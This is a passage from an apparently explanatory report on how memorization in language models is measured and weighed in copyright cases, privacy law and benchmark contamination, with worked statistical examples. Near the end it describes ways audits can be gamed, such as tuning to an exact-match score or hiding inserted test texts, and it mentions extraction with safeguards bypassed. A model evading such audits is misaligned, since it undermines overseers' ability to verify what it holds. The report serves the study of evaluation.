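The Court of Justice of the European Union is still deliberating on a related case, *Like Company v. Google*, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The case concerns chatbot answers that partly matched a Hungarian publisher's website. On 3 November 2026, the court's Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the judges, concluded that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights by reusing press articles that it retrieves in real time. The questions before the court also cover training,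 according to Electron Libre's *AI and copyright*, so its judgment could affect the Munich appeals.

### Is an output a copy?

A high overlap score does not by itself show infringement, because copyright does not protect everything in a text. US courts remove facts, ideas, standard phrases and other unprotected material before comparing two works. Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization researchers usually skip this step and therefore overstate the legal risk.

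Suppose a model's answer repeats 120 words of a 400-word news article, a coverage of 30%. If 50 of those words quote a minister and 20 are a standard description of a company, only 50 words of the newspaper's own expression remain, or 12.5% of the article. A court would then have to decide whether those 50 words are a substantial part of what the law protects, which coverage alone does not determine.

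The usual minimum match of about 37 words is not a legal threshold. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an extract of 11 words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. A test with a 37-word minimum would miss such an extract, but a lower minimum would count more coincidental matches. An expert can use long matches to prove memorization and then assess the shorter ones separately.

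How well overlap metrics suit a case also depends on the kind of work. They suit a factual news report fairly well, because its copyright protection is "thin" and mainly covers near-exact copying. A novel has "thick" protection, which can also cover its characters and narrative structure. Haviv and colleagues give the example of images that are recognizable as Super Mario but match no training image they know of, so they consider memorization unnecessary for infringement. They also consider it insufficient, because a model can memorize material that copyright does not protect, such as a phone number.

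Haviv and colleagues suggest asking four things about an output:

- Is it substantially similar to protected expression?
- Is the similarity literal?
- Does it persist across different prompts?
- Would a similar output appear without access to the original work?

The last of these is a counterfactual. A model might reproduce a recognizable character even if it had never trained on the novel, because it could have learned about the character from reviews and fan pages.

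### Was the market harmed?

The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for the original. In *Kadrey*, the judge thought the plaintiffs might have won by arguing that Meta's models would flood the market with similar books, but found that they had presented "no evidence" of this. Authors Alliance's post *On Memorization* quotes that ruling and describes how researchers are now trying to use memorization to show market harm. It also quotes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which says that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* depended partly on the lack of evidence that the models' output reproduced the books.

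Extraction tests are relevant to the harm from people reading the model's copy of a book instead of buying the original. To measure this harm, an expert has to use the product as customers do, with its safeguards on, and record how much text it produces and what that costs. Extraction tests don't measure the harm from flooding the market with new books in a similar style, which could happen without any memorization.

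Ahmed and colleagues recorded a cost of $120 for extracting text from *Harry Potter* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far more than the price of a copy, and $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is less. Price alone therefore does not rule out extraction as a substitute for buying the book. But a reader would have to know the procedure and accept an incomplete book. Lemley and Cooper doubt that users would make 1,000 attempts to get something they can already find elsewhere.

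Authors Alliance argues that isolated passages do not compete with a book, and compares them to the snippets in Google Books, which a US court accepted as fair use. The argument is convincing for a few paragraphs of a novel, but less so for song lyrics or a short news article, where a passage of the same length may be most of the work. *Whack-a-Mole* gives the example of a user who gets an article from a chatbot instead of paying to read it on the publisher's site.

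There is little data on how often ordinary users receive long copied passages, the figure most relevant to market harm. Extraction experiments can't measure this, because their prompts are designed to produce copies. Developers could estimate it by searching a random sample of answers in their usage logs for text from the works in dispute.

The effort needed to extract text may also matter to a defence that the copying is *de minimis*, or too trivial for the law to consider. Courts have sometimes applied this defence when a whole artwork appears in a film but viewers can barely see it. Lemley and Cooper suggest extending it to text in the weights that nobody can practically extract. They acknowledge that no court has done so and cite a study in which *de minimis* arguments usually failed.

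### Error rates and standards of proof

In an ordinary civil case in the United States or England, plaintiffs have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% does not necessarily meet this standard, because that rate is only the share of works the model did not train on that the test wrongly flags. The court needs to know how likely it is that the model trained on the work in question, given the test result and all the other evidence.

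Suppose a membership test flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members, and both rates apply to the works in question. A flag then multiplies the odds of membership by 20. The table shows the effect of a flag for two novelists.

| Other evidence | Chance of membership before the test | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used a pirate library that probably held the novel | 60% | 97% |
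| Nothing connects the novel with the developer's data | 2% | 29% |

The same result meets the civil standard in the first case but not in the second. A weak test can also provide enough evidence to meet that standard. If a test flags 30% of members and 10% of non-members, a flag raises the chance that a work was in the training data from 40% to 67%, although few scientists would publish a finding with a 10% false positive rate.

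Courts rarely calculate such probabilities, and the Munich court did not. Under the German code of civil procedure, judges weigh all the evidence freely and decide whether it convinces them, so a developer's own documents can count for more than any outside test. According to Authors Alliance, for example, the plaintiffs' motion in a case by music publishers against Anthropic cites an internal report that Anthropic's models "memorize A LOT, like a LOT".

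Judges in US federal courts can consider a method's error rate when deciding whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the evidence must show that the evidence more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* lists a method's known or potential error rate among the relevant factors. Meeting the Rule 702 requirement allows the jury to consider the evidence but does not prove the claim.

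A court may decline such evidence. In the Suno case, the Munich judges compared the music themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*.

### What an expert report should state

The other side's expert will look for choices that could have produced the result without memorization, or hidden it. A report is easier to defend if it states the following:

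- **The model and the work.** Results differ between versions of a model, so the report should name the exact version, the test date and the edition of the work. It should also record whether the chatbot could search the web.
- **Every attempt.** The report should give the prompts, the decoding settings and the number of attempts, including failures. One match in 100,000 attempts is different evidence from one in three.
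- **What the tester supplied.** Haviv and colleagues ask researchers to report any prior knowledge they used. A request for a song by title supplies much less than 50 tokens from the middle of a book.
- **The rule for a match.** This includes the overlap metric, the minimum length and any edits allowed. The score should appear both before and after removing quotations, notices and other unprotected material.
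- **The controls.** The expert should explain how they were chosen, give their results and state what the false-positive rate refers to. A rate for random Wikipedia passages does not automatically apply to a famous novel.
- **The effort.** A claim about market harm needs the cost and the number of attempts with the ordinary safeguards on. If the tester bypassed them, the report should explain how.

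The expert should also state a conclusion no broader than the measurement supports. The table gives examples, the last of them invented.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B reproduces nearly all of *Harry Potter* from a few opening words | These weights encode nearly the whole book | Llama models contain every book they trained on |
| The same procedure extracts nothing from *Sandman Slim* | This procedure did not extract the book | The weights encode none of its wording |
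| 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* passes the comparison with an unseen novel | The model has memorized much of the book's wording | A user could obtain two-thirds of the book |
| A novel has a higher membership score than 99% of comparable unseen novels | The score would be unusual for an unseen novel | There is a 99% chance that the developer used the novel |

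## What the measurements can show under privacy law

Ten digits reproduced by a model can do harm if they are somebody's phone number, whereas a few copied sentences from a novel seldom matter in a copyright case. A low average memorization score doesn't help the person whose number is exposed, so the scores need to be summarized differently for privacy than for copyright.

Suppose a developer picks 10,000 people at random from 10 million whose phone numbers are in the training data, and prompts the model for each number. If the model gets none right, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which would be 3,000 people. These people would barely change the average extraction rate, just as a heavily memorized book barely changes it. It is more useful to report the highest probability that the model gives to any tested person's number, and how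 many people are above a stated threshold. A random sample can easily miss the worst cases, so the developer should also look for them directly, for example among people whose details appear in many documents.

The usual 50-token minimum would exclude phone numbers, but a tester can rule out lucky matches another way. The tester computes the model's probability of the real number after the words that precede it in the training data, then does the same for 9,999 random numbers with the same area code. If the real number is the most probable, p = 1/10,000, as in the test for planted strings. Nicholas Carlini and others used a similar ranking in 2019 for secrets they had planted in training data. A top rank is good evidence of memorization unless something makes the number easy to guess, such as a run of repeated digits. It does not show that anyone could extract the number, which may still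 have a probability of one in a million.

### The European test for an anonymous model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people, but not anonymous information. Whether it applies to a model's weights therefore depends on whether they are anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to decide this in Opinion 28/2024.

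The EDPB (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities have to judge each case. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. For other models, two likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", which here means anyone whose personal data the developer used in training:

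- the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, with little or no use of prompts
- the likelihood that someone obtains the data through queries, intentionally or not.

The assessment covers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. Authorities may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one only a company's employees can use. Output filters help with the second condition but not the first, because someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

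In a copyright case, a plaintiff who fails to extract anything has little evidence. Under the EDPB's opinion, the developer has to demonstrate that its model is anonymous, so it can use failed extraction as evidence. This evidence is weak because, as the EDPB points out, passing a test against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. If an authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

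| Measurement | What it contributes to the anonymity test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average extraction rate | Little | Hides the people most at risk |
| Targeted extraction | One success can be enough to show that the model is not anonymous | Failure covers only the prompts and settings tried |
| Generation probability of a personal detail | Reveals risks too rare to appear in a small number of attempts | Depends on the prefix, and outsiders often lack access |
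| Membership inference | Matters most where membership is itself revealing, as with a clinic's patients | Unreliable for single texts |
| Retraining without the person's data | Separates what the model learned from that data from what it can infer without it | Usually too expensive for a large model |

All but the last two measurements test whether a model outputs particular text, while the legal test concerns information about a person. Hubble's models trained on paraphrased biographies could supply personal details without having memorized any one wording. A tester should therefore ask for the detail in several ways and count correct answers however they are worded.

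### What regulators and courts have said since

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a more detailed draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and invited comments until 30 October. Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. Data that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but is not automatically personal.

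The inference criterion is the most relevant to models because they have no separate records to isolate or link. An inference counts against anonymity if it concerns a particular person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on that person's data. If nobody can trace how the inference arose, the draft suggests regenerating the data from a dataset without the person's records and trying the same inference again. If the inference works equally well, it came from knowledge about people in general.

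Counterfactual memorization uses the same reasoning, but this comparison removes everything about the person, so other copies of a document can't hide its effect. A substitute that takes less compute is to ask the model about similar people who were not in the training data. If it can guess most of their nationalities from their names, a correct nationality for someone in the data is weak evidence of memorization.

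The draft also states that a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset. But in one of its examples, a technique correctly infers one employee's salary without violating the criterion, because the attacker cannot tell which of the many results is right. For a language model, this means it matters whether an attacker can recognize a correct answer. Three correct phone numbers among 10,000 might be harmless if they look like all the others, but not if the model gives them far higher probabilities or the attacker can call each number. Al Sahili and colleagues found that membership scores can separate correct completions from wrong ones fairly well, so a privacy test should include this scoring step.

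Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). A model might therefore be personal data for a developer that still has the training documents, but not for a customer who can only send prompts. This is an inference, since the ruling did not concern language models. A test report should state whose access the test simulated.

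Finding that a model is anonymous would not make its training lawful. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, applies the GDPR to collecting and storing personal data before training begins. In Britain, the Information Commission published its expectations for developers on 8 October 2026, including on people's rights over their data. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that these expectations broadly match the EU's approach but differ in details such as the documentation they require.

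### Differential privacy and audits

No set of attacks can show that every future attack will fail. Differential privacy, which the EDPB names as an example of a privacy-preserving technique, provides a guarantee of that kind. It is a property of the training procedure, which has to include some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a model. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

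P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. A developer can enforce this limit by capping each training example's effect on the weights and adding random noise to every update. Both steps tend to make the model less capable.

To see why this limits every membership attack, let S be all the models for which a given attack would flag the record. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the left side of the inequality is the attack's power, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

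power ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The argument does not depend on how the attack works, so it also covers future attacks. The false-positive rate here applies to one fixed text, so it is the one that Zhang and colleagues wanted for an accusation.

The table shows what the guarantee permits when δ is zero. It uses the inequality in both directions, with D and D′ exchanged.

| ε | Highest power at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Highest chance of membership after any attack, if it was 1% before |
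|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may still perform poorly. The opinion gives no value of ε at which the likelihood of identification would be insignificant.

The privacy guarantee depends on the definition of "record" as much as on ε. Developers may define a record as one document or one short passage, while the EDPB uses the word for everything in a dataset known to relate to the same person. If a person appears in 20 documents and the guarantee is ε = 0.5 per document, the guarantee for that person weakens to ε = 10. People who appear in many online documents are therefore the least protected, and a model is also most likely to memorize their details.

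An audit approaches the same quantity from the other side. The auditor trains models with and without a chosen record, attacks them, and rearranges the inequality:

ε ≥ ln((power − δ) / false-positive rate)

If an attack has a power of 40% at a false-positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least ln 40, or about 3.7. A developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake, perhaps in the code that adds the noise. The result is consistent with a claim of ε = 8 but doesn't confirm it, because a better attack might reveal a larger value. Only a mathematical proof about the procedure can establish the guarantee.

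The number of training runs also limits what an audit can find. Suppose an attack correctly identifies which of 2,000 models were trained with the record and which without it, with 1,000 of each. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 5.6, even if the procedure offers no privacy.

### Showing that a person's data is gone

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A developer can delete someone's documents from the stored training data, but this does not change a model that has already been trained on them. If the model's weights are not anonymous, the right may apply to them too.

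The strictest test of erasure compares the altered model with one retrained without anything about the person. If erasure is complete, nobody should be able to tell the two apart. Some researchers express this with the differential privacy inequality, putting the altered model on one side and the retrained model on the other.

Erasure requires more than stopping the model from producing the data. Suppose a phone number ranked first among 10,000 candidates, and the developer then trained the model to avoid it. The number might now rank last. It would no longer appear in answers, but anyone who could see the probabilities would find it at the bottom of the list. In a model retrained without the number, it would be about equally likely to have any rank. A single rank in the middle does not prove erasure, since it could occur by chance. But if the developer has processed erasure requests from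 1,000 people, the ranks of their numbers should be spread evenly over the whole range.

Even then, a different prompt or further training might recover the data, as further training did with novels in the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments. Anyone testing erasure should therefore repeat the measurements after training the model on unrelated personal records.

Output filters offer the least assurance. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) found that models can reproduce memorized content with small changes, which a filter for exact matches would miss. For example, it would miss a phone number spelled out in words. According to *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), machine unlearning, which changes the weights without full retraining, is still technically immature. It can make a model worse or leave behind information that is spread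 across many weights.

A developer who tries to stop a model from revealing a person's data without retraining it can show that particular tests no longer recover the data. Retraining without the data gives a stronger assurance, but only if the developer found every document about the person. Even then, a chatbot with web search could still look the information up.

### Are models databases?

In a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy institute, Stout mainly argues that regulators should not treat weights as stored personal data. Weights encode probabilities rather than rows of records, and verbatim copying is rare and concentrated in repeated or predictable text. Stout therefore places the privacy risk in what a model outputs and how people use it.

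The evidence that models rarely copy their training data is weaker than it looks. One of Stout's figures is a rate of about 0.1% for the 2021 attack on GPT-2, based on 604 confirmed copies in more than 600,000 generated texts. But the researchers checked only texts that they had ranked as likely copies, so the number of copies among the rest is unknown. Stout also acknowledges that the usual tests measure ordinary text and do not show whether someone could induce a model to reveal sensitive information. Even an accurate low average would not show that a model meets a legal test that has to hold for every person.

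Stout also lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models memorize easily. Although the words around a phone number are often predictable, its digits are not. If a model gives the right ten digits for a private individual but not for comparable people outside its training data, memorization is a much better explanation than guessing.

A model's weights may contain personal data even if they hold no records. Llama 3.1 70B has no table of sentences, yet it can reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel. The EDPB similarly reasons that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.

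Stout is right that a plausible personal detail does not prove memorization. A model may state that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago only because the name, profession and city are common. The argument is also stronger as an account of US federal law. The statutes Stout surveys apply to particular organizations, such as healthcare providers and credit bureaus, and mostly concern how they use, protect or disclose identifiable information. For a claim under those statutes, the most relevant measurement is what the deployed product reveals with its filters on. So a phone number that takes thousands of attempts to extract from unfiltered weights could matter a great deal in Europe but create no liability under these US laws.

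### Privacy risks beyond memorization

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers focus too much on memorization. They describe four other ways language models expose personal data. Providers may leak or share users' chats, and agents may pass on information from documents they can access. Models can also infer private facts from innocuous material, such as a location from a photograph, or gather scattered facts about someone from the web. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorization or cryptographic protection for chats.

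That figure doesn't show how much harm each risk causes, and it combines two topics, so the share for memorization alone is smaller. The paper's examples are more persuasive. In one, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. People use such names as answers to password recovery questions. The tool could have found the name on a page published after the model was trained, so no test of the weights would reveal this risk. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent it either, because that method limits the influence of the training data, not what a model can do with a page it is reading.

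The anonymity test has the same limit. Under the EDPB's draft, an inference about somebody who was never in the dataset does not make the dataset personal, although the inferred statement is personal data. A model could therefore pass the test and still help someone find out where a stranger lives. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has taken a broader approach. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the Council's draft guidelines cover chatbot memory and agents as well as leaks of training data, and that adoption is planned for November 2026.

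A tester can often find out whether a model looked up, inferred or memorized a detail it disclosed. If the model supplies the detail only with web search on or with a particular document in the prompt, it probably looked the detail up. If it is equally accurate about comparable people who were not in the training data, it probably inferred the detail. If neither is true, memorization is the likely explanation.

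Memorization could also become a greater risk as developers train on private conversations. Mireshghallah and Li report that, by September 2025, the major providers used consumers' chats for training unless users opted out. Stout thinks models are unlikely to reproduce details about private individuals unless many copies exist online. But someone who mentions the same illness in 50 chats may put many copies of that detail in the training data even if none are online.

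## A common procedure for all three fields

In *A Strategic Zero Draft*, Wei and Jia (2025) of the University of Southern California proposed a single standard for all three fields. They addressed it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, and named privacy, copyright and test-set contamination as the areas where memorization matters legally.

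Developers can measure memorization in three ways. The simplest is to observe how well a model completes training text, but this can't separate memorization from skill at predicting text. Comparing the model's performance on randomly chosen training and held-out texts solves that problem, but only for the kinds of text that both groups contain. If the held-out texts include few email addresses, for example, the comparison reveals little about whether the model memorized them. The third way is spiking, in which the developer adds chosen texts to the training data and can therefore decide which kinds of text to measure.

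Wei and Jia want NIST to give courts and regulators neutral technical guidance, and they consider the research mature enough for a standard. Some findings are mature enough, such as the effect of repeated copies. But different measures can rank the same texts in opposite orders, so a standard that required one score would favour one ranking over another. A standard for how to run and report tests is easier to defend.

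### What NIST has done

NIST has not taken up the proposal. Through its "zero drafts" project, NIST writes early versions of standards, which private standards organizations can then develop. On 30 July 2026, it listed two pilot topics: documentation of models and datasets, and a general framework for testing AI. Memorization was neither a pilot topic nor on the list of topics NIST might revisit, and the testing draft will not focus on specific methods. No other standards body appears to have published a method for measuring memorization.

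The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) could still be useful. It provides voluntary templates that NIST plans to submit for development into an international standard. The basic template for models makes the sections on training and evaluation optional, but anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields and makes optional ones compulsory for developers who claim to follow it. A memorization profile could require developers to report their controls and error rates without NIST having to choose a test. The profile would fit claims about weights better than claims about products, because the draft excludes output filters from its definition of a model.

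NIST's other recent work concerns evaluation in general. It includes *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a January 2026 draft, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). In July, NIST launched a programme that tests models on secret data, which it says reduces the risk of contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the first tests cover models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Testing on secret data doesn't show how much contamination has inflated scores on older tests.

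### Should developers have to spike their data?

In his 2026 dissertation, Wei argues that developers should routinely spike their training data. He hopes technical standards will make this best practice, but does not propose a law. Auditors who can only send prompts learn too little, and companies are unwilling to open their models completely. Releasing the spiked texts would be a compromise, because many measurements need only those texts and access to the model. Wei compares this compromise to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to social media companies' data.

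He also thinks spiking could help a developer in court, because judges may consider how a technology is built as well as what it does. A developer that had spiked its data could show how well its design limits memorization. His example is Aereo, which streamed broadcast television through thousands of tiny antennas, each assigned to one user. This design made each stream look like a private transmission, but the service worked much like cable television. The US Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, so the example is not entirely encouraging for developers. Measuring memorization can also give plaintiffs evidence, as Anthropic's internal report did in the music publishers' case.

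Spiking seems to do little harm to a model's performance. The Hubble insertions did not lower scores on general tests. Wei cites earlier experiments in which repeated text did significant damage, but that text made up more than 3% of the data, a far larger share than in Hubble. He also suggests that developers hold back a random part of any data they give extra weight, such as the high-quality text that Llama 3's developers repeated near the end of training. Wei and colleagues point to Apertus as evidence that some developers are already willing to insert test texts.

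A developer may need different kinds of spikes for different tests. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) compared different kinds of inserted text in fine-tuned models. Membership inference worked best with very unpredictable text, while attempts to reconstruct the text worked best when it was somewhat more predictable, because a model is more likely to generate such text.

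### Eight steps

A shared procedure can combine spiking with the matched test from Cooper and colleagues:

1. State the claim. Every tester has to name the exact model and say what the result is meant to show. A copyright claim may concern how much of a book the weights encode, a privacy claim whether someone can obtain a fact, and a benchmark claim how many points contamination added.
2. Fix the unit of text and the tolerance. The tester must use the same tolerance to decide what counts as a copy and what counts as a non-member. For a novel, the unit can be a 50-token passage with a few edits allowed. For a phone number, the format may vary but the digits may not. For a benchmark, the unit is a question with its answer, and a reworded version may count as a copy.
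3. Choose the test. In every field, the tester fixes the prompts, decoding rule and score before seeing any results. The information in the prompt has to match the claim. Fifty tokens from a novel are acceptable for showing what the weights encode, but a test of what a stranger could learn should use only what a stranger would know.
4. Choose matched controls, such as later novels, random numbers in the same format, or unpublished questions by the same writers.
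5. Set the error rate in advance. With N controls and a chosen false-positive rate α, calculate K = α(N + 1), rounded down. The tested text must score above the Kth-highest control. With 500 controls and a rate of 1%, K is 5 and the exact rate is 5/501. The most costly error is often a false accusation in a lawsuit and a missed leak in a privacy audit. For a benchmark, it is a large error in the corrected score.
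6. Run the test on the tested text and the controls, and keep all the results, including failures.
7. Report power and cost. Power comes from spiked texts of the same kind, with the number of copies stated. The main result is coverage for a book, the risk to the most exposed people for personal data, and points of inflation for a benchmark.
8. Limit the conclusion to the claim. A failed test supports no claim in any field, unless its power was high enough to make a miss unlikely.

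The last step is easy to get wrong. A 5% threshold guarantees only that the test flags at most 5% of non-members. Wei misstates this as a guarantee that positive conclusions are wrong no more than 5% of the time.

Privacy auditors might prefer to limit missed leaks rather than false alarms, for example by setting the threshold low enough to flag 95% of spiked records. This works poorly for records that appear only once. In Hubble, plain loss had an AUC of 0.54 for biographies with one copy. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 95% of those biographies also flags about 93% of unseen ones.

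### One model, three conclusions

Suppose a developer deliberately inserts test texts into its training data and publishes the finished model's weights. A tester scores a novel, a woman's phone number and a benchmark in the same way, by measuring the probability that the model generates a suffix when given its prefix. All figures in this example are invented.

| | Novel | Phone number | Benchmark |
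|---|---|---|---|
| Tested text | About 2,000 suffixes of 50 tokens | Seven digits after the area code | 500 published questions |
| Controls | 199 comparable novels published after training | 9,999 random numbers with the same area code | 500 secret questions |
| False-positive rate set in advance | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Result | 31% coverage, compared with at most 0.4% for any control | Probability of 0.00002, higher than any control | 90 questions (18%) above the threshold |

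For the novel, a suffix counts towards coverage if its probability is at least 0.001. Passages from one book are not independent, so the tester ranks whole books by coverage. The novel has higher coverage than all 199 controls, which gives p = 1/200 = 0.005. The tester can conclude that the model has memorized a substantial part of the novel. Someone who has the 50 tokens before a counted passage has at least a 95% chance of reproducing the passage within 2,995 attempts. These results don't show that a reader without the book could obtain the passage, or that the weights infringe copyright.

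The phone number comes from an old club website, and the prefix is the text before it on the page. The number ranks first among 10,000 candidates, so p = 0.0001, and the tester can conclude that the model has memorized it. An ordinary user is unlikely to see it, because it would take about 150,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating it. But anyone who downloads the weights can calculate the probability of all ten million possible numbers. The test result implies, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 3,000 of them score higher than hers. An attacker could call that many numbers, so the failure of ordinary prompts doesn't show that her data is safe.

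If her number had ranked in the middle, the conclusion would depend on the test's power. Suppose the test flags 85% of spiked numbers with 64 copies but only 4% of those with one copy. A negative result would then be some reassurance if her number was on many pages, but almost none if it appeared only once.

The designers of the benchmark wrote 1,000 questions and published a random half. The test splits each question in two and measures the probability of the second half with its answer. By chance, about five published questions would score above the threshold, so 90 is strong evidence of contamination. The tester can also estimate the contaminated share:

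share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate)

If the power is 50%, the share is (0.18 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 35%. If the power is 90%, the share is about 19%. The spiked questions show the power for each number of copies, but the tester still has to estimate how many copies of the leaked questions there were.

The model answers 72% of the published questions correctly and 70% of the secret ones. The difference is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to 7.6. The tester can conclude that the model trained on many of the questions, but not that this raised its score. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 4,000 questions in each group. Even then, the comparison would not detect any improvement that carried over to the secret questions.

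The phone number has a lower p-value than the novel mainly because random numbers are easier to produce than comparable novels. Researchers therefore can't use p-values to compare how much of each text a model has memorized, or how easily someone could extract it.

### Obstacles to a standard

Outsiders can't carry out every step on a commercial model. Without token probabilities, they must estimate the score from repeated outputs, and a probability of 0.00002 means about one success in 50,000 attempts. They may not know which texts are non-members, and only the developer can insert spikes to measure power. Unless developers cooperate, outsiders can find some memorization but can't tell how much they missed.

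Developers could also train their models to do well on a published measure. A method that prevents only exact 50-token copies would improve an exact-match score but still allow copies with small changes. Developers could also manipulate spikes by inserting them early in training, when a model is likely to forget them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors report when the spikes were inserted. It also warns that a low score does not guarantee privacy in general, even for spikes inserted many times.

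If an outside auditor supplies the spikes, the developer might recognize and remove them. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested this with random DNA sequences, which were hard to distinguish from real DNA by their content but could be identified by their length, because they had 64 letters while the training sequences had 256. Random strings would be much easier to spot in English prose, so an auditor would need spikes that look like ordinary documents.

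Suitable controls are also limited. Testing at a false-positive rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 controls, which are easy to get for phone numbers but hard to get for novels by comparable authors. Published controls can enter the next model's training data, so testers have to keep finding new texts, and they have to check those texts because new books quote old ones. Publishers and benchmark designers could hold back a random part of their material as controls, but an author can't do that with a book that is already on sale.

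Financial interests make it harder to agree on who should write the rules. Cooper and colleagues note that memorization papers are now often cited in litigation. Two members of their team were at Google, the defendant in *Like Company*, and another, Lemley, has represented Meta and Anthropic. Wei and colleagues acknowledge US government funding and a gift from a research centre that their university runs with Amazon. These connections do not show that the findings are wrong, and both teams have published their code. But the choice of unit and tolerance can decide a case, so a standards committee would need members without a stake in the outcome.

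### The case for separate methods

The strongest reason to keep the methods separate is that the choices that differ between fields often determine the result. For example, counting reworded questions makes sense for a benchmark, but the same rule in a copyright case could count ideas that copyright doesn't protect. Haviv and colleagues' argument that infringement needs its own test would still apply even if everyone agreed on how to measure memorization.

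A model could also do well on a common standard based on generation probability and still cause harm that involves no copied wording. For example, it could learn personal details from paraphrases, or training on similar questions could raise its benchmark scores. Specialists in each field may be better able to notice what a shared standard misses.

These are good reasons for each field to use its own scores and thresholds, but weaker reasons for separate rules on controls and error rates, because missing or poorly matched controls have caused problems in all three. Examples include WikiMIA, the coverage figures in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* and partial-prompt tests of benchmarks.
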